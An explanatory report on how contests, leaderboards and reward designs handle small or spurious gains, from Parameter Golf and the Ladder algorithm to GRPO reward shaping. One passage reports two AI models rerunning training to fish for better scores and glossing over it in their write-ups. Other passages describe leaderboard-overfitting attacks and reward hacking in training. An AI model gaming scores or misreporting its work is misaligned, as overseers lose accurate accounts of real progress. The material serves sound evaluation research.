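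The most detailed study of small gains covers Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest in spring 2026 to train the best language model within strict limits on file size and training time. In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) analysed 2,037 pull requests (proposed changes to the contest's shared code). The best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 bits per byte, or 13.6%, although single techniques rarely gave more than 1%. A fall that large takes about 15 gains of 1%.

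Not all of this progress came from better modelling. Much of the early progress came from correcting a deliberately naive starting point. One change lowered the score by 0.032 without altering the model, by giving it more of the preceding text during scoring. This required 16 times as many passes through the model, so its value to a user depends on the price of computing.

It is also hard to tell which techniques improved the scores. Paudel and Sheshappanavar first compared the average scores of entries with and without each technique. GPTQ, a method for compressing a model's weights, appeared to improve the score by 0.155, nearly as much as the entire 0.166 gained in the contest. But GPTQ was used in the strong later entries and not in the weak early ones, so the difference also included the effects of everything else that had improved in the meantime.

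When Paudel and Sheshappanavar repeated the comparison among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10, almost every technique's gain shrank to around zero or slightly below. The techniques may still have helped. An entry without GPTQ could get below 1.10 only if something else made up for it, so choosing entries by score hides part of the benefit. When nearly everyone used a technique, there are also few entries without it to compare with. The researchers note that only a controlled test, which reruns entries with one technique switched off, would measure that technique's effect.

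The clearest exception was n-gram backoff, an old method that predicts text from counts of short sequences. It kept an advantage of 0.080, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.10, but this advantage depends heavily on scores that OpenAI had not verified. Every entry in the group scored below 1.10, so the entries with this technique must have averaged below 1.02, which is better than the best verified score.

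The size of a gain also depends on what others have already found. METR (2026) lists this among the limitations of its measure of how well agents optimise. An agent will probably score lower on a problem if other agents have already improved the solution.

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports results for AI agents on Parameter Golf, where any lower valid score counted as an improvement. In 91 trials, a single agent made three improvements, the largest of 0.00122. A team of specialist agents made seven, the largest of 0.00406, and at least four of the seven built on earlier trials in the same set. The counts alone don't show how the gains differed in size or which would appear again if the runs were repeated. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, for example, confirming a gain of 0.00122 would take nine runs of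 each version.

### Scoring by the share of a human gain

When people have already improved on a baseline, their gain gives a natural unit for measuring an agent's:

share = (agent's score − baseline score) / (human method's score − baseline score).

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a way to further train a language model. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen this method.

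On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human gain. But it made training much slower, and the share fell to 15% at equal training times. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Epoch's full report (Owen, 2026). Owen and Bye treat this as no improvement in their summary.

Under a win/loss score against the baseline, Sol's method would have received the same mark as the human one, and Fable 5's might have passed too. If a win meant matching the human method, both models would have scored zero, and so would a later model that reached 90%. The share distinguishes all of these cases. Epoch's adjustment for training time also revealed a drawback that the raw score left out.

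The models' own write-ups would have been a poor way to tell worthless gains from real ones. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model, but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work they built on. Owen and Bye excluded the gains from the reruns. They call the reruns likely reward hacking, because the transcripts show that both models recognised the effect on their scores, but leave open how far it was intentional.

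Prime Intellect used a similar scale for its speedrun, with a baseline of 3,290 training steps and a human record of 2,600. Both models beat the baseline, but Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps and closed 81.7% of the gap, while Kimi K2.7 reached 3,240 and closed 7.2%. Fable 5's very different results in the two tests suggest that the share isn't a general measure of research ability. The speedrun rewards many small adjustments to a known recipe, while Epoch's task called for a new method.

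The share of the gap closed also varies by chance. In Prime Intellect's experiment, two runs of the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, which is 8 percentage points of the gap. The difference between Kimi K2.7's 7.2% and Muse Spark 1.2's 8.7% is therefore no evidence that either model is better. If the human record had been only 100 steps below the baseline, the same 54 steps would have been 54 percentage points.

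## By how much should a new entry have to beat the old best?

A contest that ranks entries by raw score gives the whole prize to the leader, however small the lead. Suppose the best entry labels 90.00% of 10,000 test images correctly and a rival labels 90.01%. The rival takes first place because of a single image. If entrants can read each other's code, the easiest way to win is to copy the leading entry and add a small change, and the person who found the large improvement then loses the prize.

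The usual remedy is to replace the old best only if a new entry beats it by at least a minimum margin, δ. Choosing δ is difficult, and share trading is a simple example.

### One cent on the stock exchange

An exchange fills the highest bid for a share first and, among equal bids, the earliest. If one trader has bid $20.00 a share for 1,000 shares and a second bids $20.0001, the second goes to the front of the queue for 10 cents more in total. Mondaq's *SEC Revises Tick Size, Access Fees And Round-Lot Definition* explains that traders have little incentive to show their orders if others can get ahead of them so cheaply. In 2005 the SEC adopted Rule 612, the sub-penny rule, which sets a minimum step of one cent for quoted prices of $1 or more, so getting ahead of the first trader's order now costs $10.

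The step also blocks some real competition. If buyers and sellers of a share would otherwise quote prices 0.4 cents apart, the rule keeps them a cent apart, and someone who buys 1,000 shares and resells them at those prices loses $10 instead of $4. In 2024 the SEC therefore approved a half-cent step for shares whose average gap between buying and selling prices is 1.5 cents or less. It estimated that this would cover almost 1,800 stocks and about 66% of share volume, according to Davis Polk's *Reg NMS resized*. The SEC had also proposed a step of a tenth of a cent, but dropped it after commenters warned that it might make queue-jumping easy again.

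The half-cent step has not taken effect. A court rejected a challenge to it in October 2025, but the SEC has since delayed it to November 2027, as FindKnowDo's *SEC Extends Compliance Deadlines for Tick-Size and Access-Fee Rules* reports. The minimum is therefore still one cent. It applies only to quoted prices, so a dealer who fills a customer's order privately can still beat the quoted price by a fraction of a cent.

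### How random guesses can top a leaderboard

In a machine-learning competition, a tiny lead may not reflect a real improvement. Entrants typically submit predicted labels for a test set whose true labels the organiser keeps secret, and a public leaderboard shows each entry's score. Entrants can use those scores to learn about the secret labels.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no machine learning. Suppose the test set has 4,000 yes/no labels and an entrant submits 1,000 files of random guesses. About half of the files score above 50% by luck, and those average about 50.6%. The entrant keeps them and takes a majority vote on each label. Each file is right slightly more often than chance on this test set, so combining 500 of them raises the score to about 61%. On new data the same method would still get 50%.

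Blum and Hardt prove that the false gain from this attack grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test labels. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, rounded its public scores to five decimal places at the time. This rounding is far too fine to stop the attack, because luck alone moves a score on 4,000 labels by nearly 0.01.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose an algorithm that withholds small improvements. It uses error rates, so lower is better, and its fixed step η serves as δ.

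1. Before the first submission, set the published best R to infinity.
2. Measure the new entry's error on the secret labels.
3. If the error is below R − η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new R.
4. Otherwise, publish the old R again.

Suppose the required margin η is 0.01 and the published best error R is 0.20. An entrant whose error is 0.195 sees only 0.20 and cannot tell whether the entry was slightly better or much worse. An entry with an error of 0.187 changes the published best to 0.19, and the next entry must have an error below 0.18 to change it again.

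Because errors lie between 0 and 1, the published best can change only about 1/η times, no matter how many files people submit, so an attacker gets little information from it. Even if η were zero, so that every new best counted, 1,000 random files would set only about seven records, and a majority vote of seven files gains far less than a vote of 500. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the Ladder's published score stayed within the range that luck would produce among k random files, while the score under Kaggle's rule moved steadily away from the true score.

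The guarantee covers any strategy, including ones that use all the earlier feedback. With high probability, the published best stays within a constant times

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

of the true error of the best entry so far. The cube root comes from a trade-off in η. The step and the rounding hide improvements of up to about η. But a smaller η lets the leaderboard change more often, which reveals more about the secret labels and allows an overfitting error of about √(log(kn)/(ηn)). The two errors are equal when η is about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). A finer step would therefore make the guarantee worse, even though the scores would look more precise.

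### Letting the data set the step

Organisers seldom know the best η in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that does not use it. It compares the new entry with the current best on each of the n test items, takes the standard deviation s of the differences, and publishes the new score only if the improvement exceeds s/√n. That threshold is one standard error, so a useless change chosen in advance would pass about 15% of the time. Blum and Hardt call the test a heuristic because entrants choose their files after seeing feedback and the algorithm does not correct for repeated attempts.

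They replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition under this rule, and the top ten changed only slightly. They also tested whether the leading entry was really better than each of the next nine. After a correction for multiple tests, only the entries ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the leader, so a prize for first place would have depended largely on luck.

The version without a fixed step guards much better against luck than against trivial improvements. Suppose a copy of the best entry corrects two of its 4,000 answers. The improvement of 2/4,000 exceeds the standard error of √2/4,000, so the copy passes. An entrant can exploit this by flipping two yes/no answers at random and trying again after each failure. If the best entry is wrong on 20% of items, both changes are right about once in 25 attempts. A thousand attempts would produce about 36 successes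 and raise the public score by 1.8 percentage points, although the entrant would have learned nothing that helps with new data. A fixed step of 0.01 would block all of these improvements.

### Limits on the guarantee

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the guarantee by adding random noise to both the comparison and the published score. This reduces the worst-case error from about n^(−1/3) to about n^(−0.4), where n is the number of test items. Ignoring constants and logarithms, keeping the error within 0.01 takes a million test items under the original bound and 100,000 under the new one. It would take 10,000 if entrants fixed all their entries in advance. Hardt also proved that no algorithm can beat the original rate if its published scores stay close to the measured ones, so some inaccuracy in the published scores helps improve the guarantee.

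An entrant can collect more feedback by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items the Ladder needs then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. This matters more now that one person can run many AI agents.

Several criteria create a similar problem, because an entry can be the best under one weighting of them but not under another. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the size of the test set needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a ceiling proportional to √k. They then attacked four language-model benchmarks with entries that chose at random which of two models should answer each question. One leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, while the other revealed an entry's scores on every task unless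 an earlier entry was at least as good on all tasks and better on one.

In the attack on HELM Capabilities, one of the four benchmarks, an entry counted as a false winner if it came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones.

| Leaderboard | False winners, no margin | False winners, margin of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score only | 56.0% | 8.4% |
| Scores on every task | 93.2% | 66.8% |

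The margin worked well for the single score and poorly for the detailed one. Raising it further produced fewer false winners, but Allouah and Duchi warn that larger margins can also keep real improvements from being published, which makes the published best less accurate. Their experiment shows what a deliberate attacker can do, but they leave open how often ordinary development causes the same harm.

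### A margin that grows with use

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements protect themselves much as the Ladder does. An agent in a keep-if-better loop responds to every improvement, so it lacks that protection.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces REUSE, an acceptance rule for such loops. The agent learns only whether the system accepted a change, not the score. REUSE counts every sequence of acceptances and rejections that could have occurred so far and divides a fixed error rate among all the comparisons those sequences could lead to. If the test data are a fair sample that the agent never otherwise sees, then with a chosen probability, such as 95%, every accepted change is a real improvement.

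The required gain is roughly

√(2dL/n),

where d is the share of test items on which the old and new versions get different results, n is the number of items, and L grows as the error allowance for each comparison shrinks. Suppose d is 10%, n is 2,000 and the agent proposes eight changes per round. The formula asks for a gain of about 2.7 percentage points in the first round. By round 100, after three accepted changes, it asks for 6.0. With 10,000 test items these figures fall to 1.2 and 2.7.

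Sun and colleagues had a small Qwen model improve a program that classifies forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds. The table covers 30 runs per rule with 2,000 test items. An accepted change counts as false if it brought no gain on 50,000 other items.

| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted per run | False, all runs | Final true gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, if better at all | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
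| Significant at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| 5% divided equally among all 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

The loop that accepted everything made as much real progress as REUSE, which agrees with Hu and Tang's finding that stricter rules did not produce better final instructions. The strict rule mainly gave a more accurate record of which changes had helped. REUSE's large lead over the equal division is harder to explain because, with eight proposals per round, REUSE's formula is the stricter one once it has accepted a change. Leniency can explain the lead only before then. The experiment is stronger evidence that a loop can reach the same result with a quarter as many accepted changes than it is for these particular thresholds.

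### Parameter Golf and the NanoGPT speedrun

In Parameter Golf, OpenAI's contest for small language models, a new record had to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, and entrants had to supply enough training runs to show a gain of that size at p below 0.01. A nat is about 1.44 bits. If the margin is per token (the piece of text a model predicts in one step) and a token covers about 2.4 bytes, 0.005 nats is about 0.003 bits per byte. None of the three improvements that the single research agent made in its 91 trials would have set a record, since the largest was 0.00122.

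Entrants had to prove a gain of 0.005 nats, not just a gain above zero, so in practice they had to beat the old record by more than 0.005. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.002 nats and the old record's score is known exactly. An entry that is truly 0.005 better would pass only 1% of the time. An entry that is 0.006 better needs 41 runs for an 80% chance of passing, and one that is 0.008 better needs 5. Each run takes up to ten minutes on eight expensive processors.

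The NanoGPT speedrun (in the public modded-nanogpt repository) applies its significance test to a different quantity. Entrants compete on training time, but they must show at p < 0.01 that their model reaches an average validation loss of 3.28 or lower. Their code must also run faster than the previous record on the same hardware. The test stops people from claiming a record from a loss that was low by chance, but the rules set no minimum saving in time. An entrant whose model reaches 3.27 also has a reason to shorten training until the loss is only just low enough. Both contests waive the significance test for changes that only make the same computation run faster, since these should not affect what the model learns.

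Parameter Golf's margin didn't prevent trivial entries. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants, the vast majority of whom mentioned using AI coding agents. Many submissions were small changes to existing top scorers. OpenAI considers this partly useful, because good ideas spread quickly and other people refined them. One of the nine record entries it praised had combined several earlier improvements and then made a deeper model work. But when an entry broke the rules and scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied it and continued in the same direction.

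Requiring a margin limits who can take the record but not how many people try. On some days OpenAI received hundreds of submissions, too many to inspect by hand, so it built an automated reviewer to flag entries for its staff. It also ran a separate track for entries that did not set records, and judged them more on whether the approach was interesting than on the score. Unlike any choice of δ, the separate track gives people a reason to try something new that does not yet beat a heavily tuned leader.

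In the contest's terms, OpenAI described the leaderboard rank as "for entertainment purposes only" and promised no reward for it. But OpenAI also used the contest to look for talented researchers, so a high rank could still be worth having.

### Records that moved by one part in 19 million

Together AI launched EinsteinArena in March 2026 as a site where AI agents compete and collaborate on open mathematical problems. Anyone's agent can download the best solutions, discuss them and submit improvements, and a verifier program scores each submission. Any gain over an agent's own best score updates that agent's entry, but to take first place on a problem, the agent must beat the leader's score by a margin δ that the organisers set for that problem (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026, *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*).

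The margin δ by which a new entry had to beat the old best was meant to be low enough to encourage step-by-step progress, but high enough to exclude insignificant modifications and floating-point differences, which arise when computers round numbers differently. By May 2026, agents had improved the best known results on 11 problems, by enormously varying amounts.

| Problem | Previous best | New best | Change |
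|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 21 circles in a rectangle | 2.365832133 | 2.365832255 | 1 part in 19 million |
| Spreading 50 points over a sphere | 0.5134719 | 0.5134721 | 1 part in 2.6 million |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 593 | 604 | 1.9% |
| Flat polynomials (lower is better) | 1.34093 | 1.28093 | 4.5% |
| Prime number theorem | 0.92129 | 0.99490 | 8.0% |

The circle result suggests that δ on that problem was about a ten-millionth or less. The verifier gives the same answer every time, so noise is not a concern. But the score can't show whether the gain is trivial, so someone has to compare the new arrangement with the old one. Agents might have polished the old arrangement to one more decimal place, which teaches mathematicians very little, or found a different arrangement that is only slightly better.

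The opposite danger is that a tiny change in score can be the important one, as in the kissing number problem. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 582 spheres for about 40 years, before recent work raised this to 593. The task on EinsteinArena was to arrange 594. The platform scored each attempt by its total overlap so that agents could see partial progress, but an arrangement is valid only if the overlap is exactly zero.

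For a while, several agents made small improvements to arrangements with an overlap of about 0.156, and none of them came close to a solution. One agent then found a different arrangement with an overlap of 0.0119. Others reduced the overlap to about 10⁻¹⁰ and then 10⁻⁵⁰, and finally noticed that the numbers were close to whole numbers and replaced them with exact ones. The last steps improved the score by less than any sensible fixed δ, but they turned a failed attempt into a new mathematical result. Agents working for the organisers later extended the method to 604 spheres.

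Ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, could not check overlaps that small. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) describes how the organisers had to rewrite the verifier to use 80 digits while the agents were still competing. A margin large enough to cover rounding errors would have been simpler, but it would have hidden the difference between nearly valid and valid entries.

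Bianchi and colleagues worry that a public leaderboard may "bias agents toward short-horizon score chasing" and away from ideas that take longer to produce results, though they present this as an open question. The agents' work on the kissing number problem is some reason for optimism, because they shared methods that helped their competitors, but we can't tell from one success how many slower ideas they ignored.

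### Choosing δ

Organisers often use a single minimum margin to exclude both lucky scores and gains too small to matter. The next table shows how badly this works when each entry gets only one run. It assumes that the old record's true score is known and that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ.

| Margin | A useless entry passes | At least one of 100 useless entries passes | A real gain of 2σ passes |
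|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| 1σ | 16% | Over 99.9% | 84% |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 90% | 50% |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 13% | 16% |
| 1σ, average of 16 runs | 0.003% | 0.3% | Over 99.9% |

When each result comes from a single run, a margin δ large enough to reject most lucky results also rejects most real gains of 2σ. Averaging 16 runs nearly eliminates both lucky acceptances and wrongly rejected gains, so organisers can set δ to the smallest gain worth having. Where repeating runs is impractical, organisers have to use a larger δ and miss some real progress.

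Small gains that add up can still count under a large δ, as long as entrants can keep them and submit them together. EinsteinArena's two rules allow this, because an agent can save any gain in its own entry and needs the margin only to take first place. A research loop could likewise build on small gains but report progress only when their total passes δ on fresh data.

A fixed δ also becomes harder to meet as a field matures, because the remaining gains shrink. Organisers can lower it, as the SEC plans to do for shares with narrow gaps between prices, or define it as a fraction of the distance to a known limit. On a reused test set, however, the margin must grow as the contest goes on, according to REUSE's formula. Collecting new test data resolves this conflict; it is costly but keeps a small margin meaningful.

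Once entrants know δ, it becomes a new pass mark, and their improvements may cluster at or just above it, as Duplantis's one-centimetre records do. Entrants can also still slice a larger gain. If δ is 0.005, an entrant with a gain of 0.012 can set two records, each 0.006 better than the last.

Economists have also studied margins as a way to motivate effort. Barry Nalebuff and Joseph Stiglitz (1983) considered tournaments in which a contestant must beat the others by a certain margin to win the prize. In a simple version, two equally able people compete, luck gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of 1, and the sponsor keeps the prize if the lead is below 1. Extra effort is less likely to decide the result than in a contest without a margin, so the sponsor needs a prize about 65% larger to provide the same incentive. But someone wins it only 32% of the time, so the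 average payment falls by almost half. The sponsor therefore benefits from the margin, as long as contestants are still willing to enter for about half the expected pay.

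## Which reward designs leave little to gain from trivial improvements?

A minimum margin determines which gains count, but the designer still has to decide how much reward each gain earns. That choice affects whether an agent gets more reward from one large improvement or from many small ones.

### Three payment rules on one example

Suppose an agent can raise a score by a total of 10 points, in one step or several, and the minimum margin is 1 point. The designer might give a fixed bonus of 5 for every gain of at least 1, a reward equal to the gain, or a reward equal to only the part of the gain above 1. The last column shows the average reward for a change that does nothing, if measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the agent is not penalized for losses.

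| Payment rule | Ten slices of 1 | Five slices of 2 | One leap of 10 | One useless change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus of 5 | 50 | 25 | 5 | 0.11 |
| The gain itself | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.20 |
| The gain minus 1 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 0.004 |

When the reward equals the measured gain, splitting an improvement into smaller ones earns nothing extra. But this design rewards useless changes the most, because any that measure above zero by luck earn something. If the rule also subtracts measured losses, as potential-based shaping does when an agent loses progress, the average reward for a useless change falls to zero.

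Subtracting the margin discourages slicing an improvement into separate claims, since each claim loses 1 point. It also avoids a jump in reward at the margin. A gain of 1.01 earns 0.01, whereas under the fixed bonus it earns 5 and a gain of 0.99 earns nothing.

The drawback is that a real gain below 1 earns nothing on its own. An agent that can store its gains can avoid this by combining them, so that ten gains of 0.9 earn 8. Most language-model training rewards each attempt separately, so the model cannot do this. The rule also encourages an agent that can store gains to delay giving users an improvement, because two gains of 3 earn 4 if it claims them separately and 5 if it waits and combines them.

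These totals matter only if the training method preserves the relative sizes of rewards. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so an attempt that gains 1.01 while the other seven gain nothing gets the same advantage as if it had gained all 10 points. Omitting this division is one way to preserve the difference.

### Why neither fine nor coarse scores are safe

Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that reward hacking comes from scores that discard too much. Finer scores discard less, but they can also contain meaningless differences. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that many popular reward models are "oversensitive", meaning they give different scores to equally good answers. A test that uses only pairs with a clear winner would miss this fault, so the paper proposes two measures, one for how well a model separates good answers from bad ones and one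 for how well it avoids separating answers of equal quality.

Coarser scores can help. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes a model trained for empathetic conversation, with a reward based on the probability that its reply was better than a reference reply. Turning that probability into a discrete reward gave better results than using it directly, and reward hacking began later, though it still occurred.

Coarse scores also produce more ties, which provide no training signal. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) compared adding up rubric points with a finer score based on statistical methods from exam design. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the finer score reduced the share of tied pairs by 2% to 58%. Fewer ties are useful only if the new differences reflect quality, which counting ties does not measure.

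Rounding rewards does not solve the magnification problem either. It makes near-ties rarer, but Li and colleagues prove that under GRPO, beating the other responses by one rounding step still counts as much as being the only success among failures.

### A pass/fail reward that ran out of signal

Tan, Yu and colleagues (*PAPO*, 2026) encountered both problems when they trained models on maths. With a pass/fail reward, answers give no training signal when their group is all right or all wrong. The share of such answers from a 7-billion-parameter model rose from about 40% to 69% during training. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% and then fell to 43.0%.

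They also tried rewarding only the quality of the reasoning, which another language model scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. Accuracy rose to 44.0% in the first 300 steps. Then the answers grew steadily longer, and accuracy collapsed to 2.4% while the reward approached its maximum. On one hard number theory problem, all three sampled answers began sensibly, then switched to solving the same unrelated exercise about vectors. The scoring model apparently gave high scores to a tidy solution even when it answered a different question.

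The PAPO method calculates two advantages and adds them. One compares right and wrong answers across the whole group. The other compares reasoning scores among the right answers only, so a wrong answer cannot gain from looking thorough. Accuracy reached 51.3%, and the share of answers without a signal stayed at about 44%.

Tan and colleagues tested whether any extra signal would have worked as well by replacing the reasoning score with random numbers or answer length. The table gives accuracy on OlympiadBench in a matched set of runs.

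| Extra score | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (pass/fail only) | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Reasoning quality | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Random, three levels | 42.4% | 37.4% |
| Random, five levels | 42.9% | 38.5% |
| Length, among right answers | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Length, among all answers | 43.1% | 1.7% |

The random scores did worse than no extra score, which is good evidence that a designer should not fill in missing signal with meaningless differences. The last row, from a 1,090-step run, also suggests that Yu's 40-step test of rewarding longer wrong answers may have been too short to show the damage.

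PAPO can also magnify small differences in reasoning scores, because it divides the scores by their standard deviation among the right answers. Suppose six of eight answers are right, and the judge gives five of them 1 and the other 0.5. The answer with the lower mark gets 0.58 for being right and −2.24 for its reasoning, a total of −1.66. A wrong answer gets −1.73, so training discourages the two almost equally. In a group of 16 with eight right answers, one of which scores 0.5 and the rest 1, the right answer with the lower mark would get a lower total than a wrong one (−1.65 against −1). The method therefore depends heavily on the judge. PAPO's judge was fairly accurate, agreeing with the majority of three human annotators on 94.6% of right answers in a sample.

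### Rewards that flatten out

Another approach keeps the fine score but makes further gains worth less once an answer is already good. It suits reward models that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. These models usually assume that people prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability

sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the score r has no upper limit.

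Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, explain why this causes trouble. Suppose one answer beats a good reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. A person would hardly notice the difference, but their scores differ by 2.3. With a penalty of strength β = 1 for drifting from the starting model, training on the raw score makes the second answer about e²·³, or 10, times as likely relative to the first as it was before. They propose the transformed reward

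u(y) = log sigmoid(r(y) − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer. The relative probability then rises only by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

This curve is nearly straight well below the reference and nearly flat well above it, so training concentrates on poor answers. In their experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed reward beat the raw one under both evaluators and at every penalty strength. It also reduced two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling the user to consult a professional.

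If the reference score is too low, the reward flattens before the answers are good, and if it is too high, the transformation has almost no effect. Using a reference score of zero for every prompt did worse than using the raw reward. For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm and use

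r′(y) = sigmoid(r(y) − r_ref),

averaged over one or more reference answers. This reward always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the log-sigmoid can fall without limit for bad answers. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and had another language model compare its answers with those of the model before this training. The win rates below are adjusted for length, and 50% means no change.

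| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Raw score, clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

The clipped reward also had limits, but they moved with the running mean and could rise with the scores, which may be why they gave no protection. The sigmoid's limits are fixed, and it flattens in the region where this reward model's predicted win rates stopped matching the judge's verdicts, above about 0.8.

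The benefits were less consistent in other settings. With GRPO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 when trained on the raw score. With the sigmoid, the win rate still fell as the reward rose, ending near 0.62. A Qwen model trained with GRPO did slightly better with the raw score than with the sigmoid (0.84 against 0.81). Fu and colleagues report that the sigmoid did little to improve the best model reached during training. It mainly kept the model good for longer, so the choice of when to stop training mattered less.

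They suggest that the effect is smaller under GRPO because the sigmoid mainly stabilises PPO's baseline network, which GRPO lacks. GRPO's division by σ may also explain this. If four answers score 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 above the reference, the sigmoid shrinks the gaps between them about 170-fold, but dividing by σ scales them up again, and the best answer's advantage falls only from 1.34 to 1.30.

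How much the reward flattens also depends on how good the answer already is, not on the size of the improvement. A 0.1 increase in the raw score raises the reward by 0.025 at the reference score and by 0.0006 five points above it. This discourages continued polishing of good answers but still rewards trivial improvements to average ones well.

### Gating a secondary reward

Gating means giving a secondary reward, such as one for good formatting or brevity, only when the main task has succeeded. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) used gating in *QuarkMedSearch* to train an agent that answers difficult medical questions by searching the web. A correct answer earns 1.0 if it follows the required format and 0.8 if it does not. A wrong answer earns 0 regardless of format.

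Lin and colleagues compared this gated reward with one that added a format score to a correctness score. With the summed reward, the format score rose throughout training while correctness fluctuated without improving, even though format was only a small part of the total. They explain that such an agent learns to force out an answer before it runs out of space, right or wrong, because a finished answer earns the format reward. With the gate, correctness and format improved together. GRPO magnifies small reward differences within groups where every attempt fails, which probably contributed to the summed reward's failure. The comparison consists of one pair of training curves, so it shows the pattern more clearly than the size of the effect.

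A gate gives all failed answers the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from a group where every answer fails. Lin and colleagues removed questions that were too hard or too easy partly for this reason. Hu and colleagues instead rewarded partial progress without a gate on their long computer tasks, which is reasonable when a program can compare the unfinished work with a known solution.

Gating also doesn't stop GRPO from magnifying small reward differences when every answer is correct. If seven of eight correct answers follow the format, the eighth earns only 0.2 less, but GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65. That may be acceptable for formatting, but the collapses under brevity bonuses suggest it can be dangerous for length.

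A gate may also improve accuracy very little. Tan and colleagues tried multiplying their pass/fail result by the reasoning score, so that wrong answers earned nothing. This prevented the collapse, but the best accuracy was 46.7%, compared with 46.3% for pass/fail alone. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the gap between right and wrong outweighed the differences in reasoning scores.

Adding log-sigmoid rewards gives a softer gate, which suits goals that have no clear pass mark. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training on that sum favours neither. With β = 1, training on the sum of the transformed rewards multiplies the balanced answer's probability relative to the other's by 1.8, because a very high score on one goal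 no longer makes up for a poor score on the other.

### Weighting scores by their reliability

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, score every answer twice and reduce the influence of answers whose training score looks too high. In their medical experiment, one language model graded answers against a rubric, and this grade was the reward. A different model graded the same answers without the rubric. If D is the first score minus the second, the answer's weight is

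w = exp(−2 × max(0, D/0.1 − 1.645)).

An answer keeps its full weight while D is below about 0.16. The weight falls to 0.49 when D is 0.2 and to 0.07 when D is 0.3.

STAR-GRPO applies these weights before it normalises the group's scores. Suppose seven answers score 0 and a suspicious one scores 1 with a weight of 0.05. If GRPO normalises first and applies the weights afterwards, the suspicious answer's advantage shrinks from 2.65 to 0.13, but each of the other seven still gets −0.38 because the doubtful score has raised the group's mean. Under STAR-GRPO, the suspicious answer's advantage is at most 0.05, and the others' advantages stay within about 0.007 of zero. The method also reduces the update for a group whose scores are all doubtful.

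Tian and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way and had a third language model, which was not used in training, judge the results.

| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the training judge | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Score from the independent judge | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Share of rubric points that only the training judge credited | 24.6% | 22.0% |

The training score fell slightly while the independent score rose, as expected if the model relied less on the training judge's mistakes. But much of the gap between the two judges' scores remained. STAR-GRPO also replaces each group's standard deviation with a scale shared across the batch. That change alone could reduce how much the small differences in near-ties are magnified, and the main comparison does not separate its effect from that of the weights.

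The method needs a second scoring call for every answer. It also can't detect an error that both scorers make, because equal errors cancel when it subtracts one score from the other. If both scorers score long answers slightly too high, those answers keep their full weight. A trivial improvement that is real will usually keep its full weight too, because two reliable scorers should agree about it.

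### Declaring ties below the noise floor

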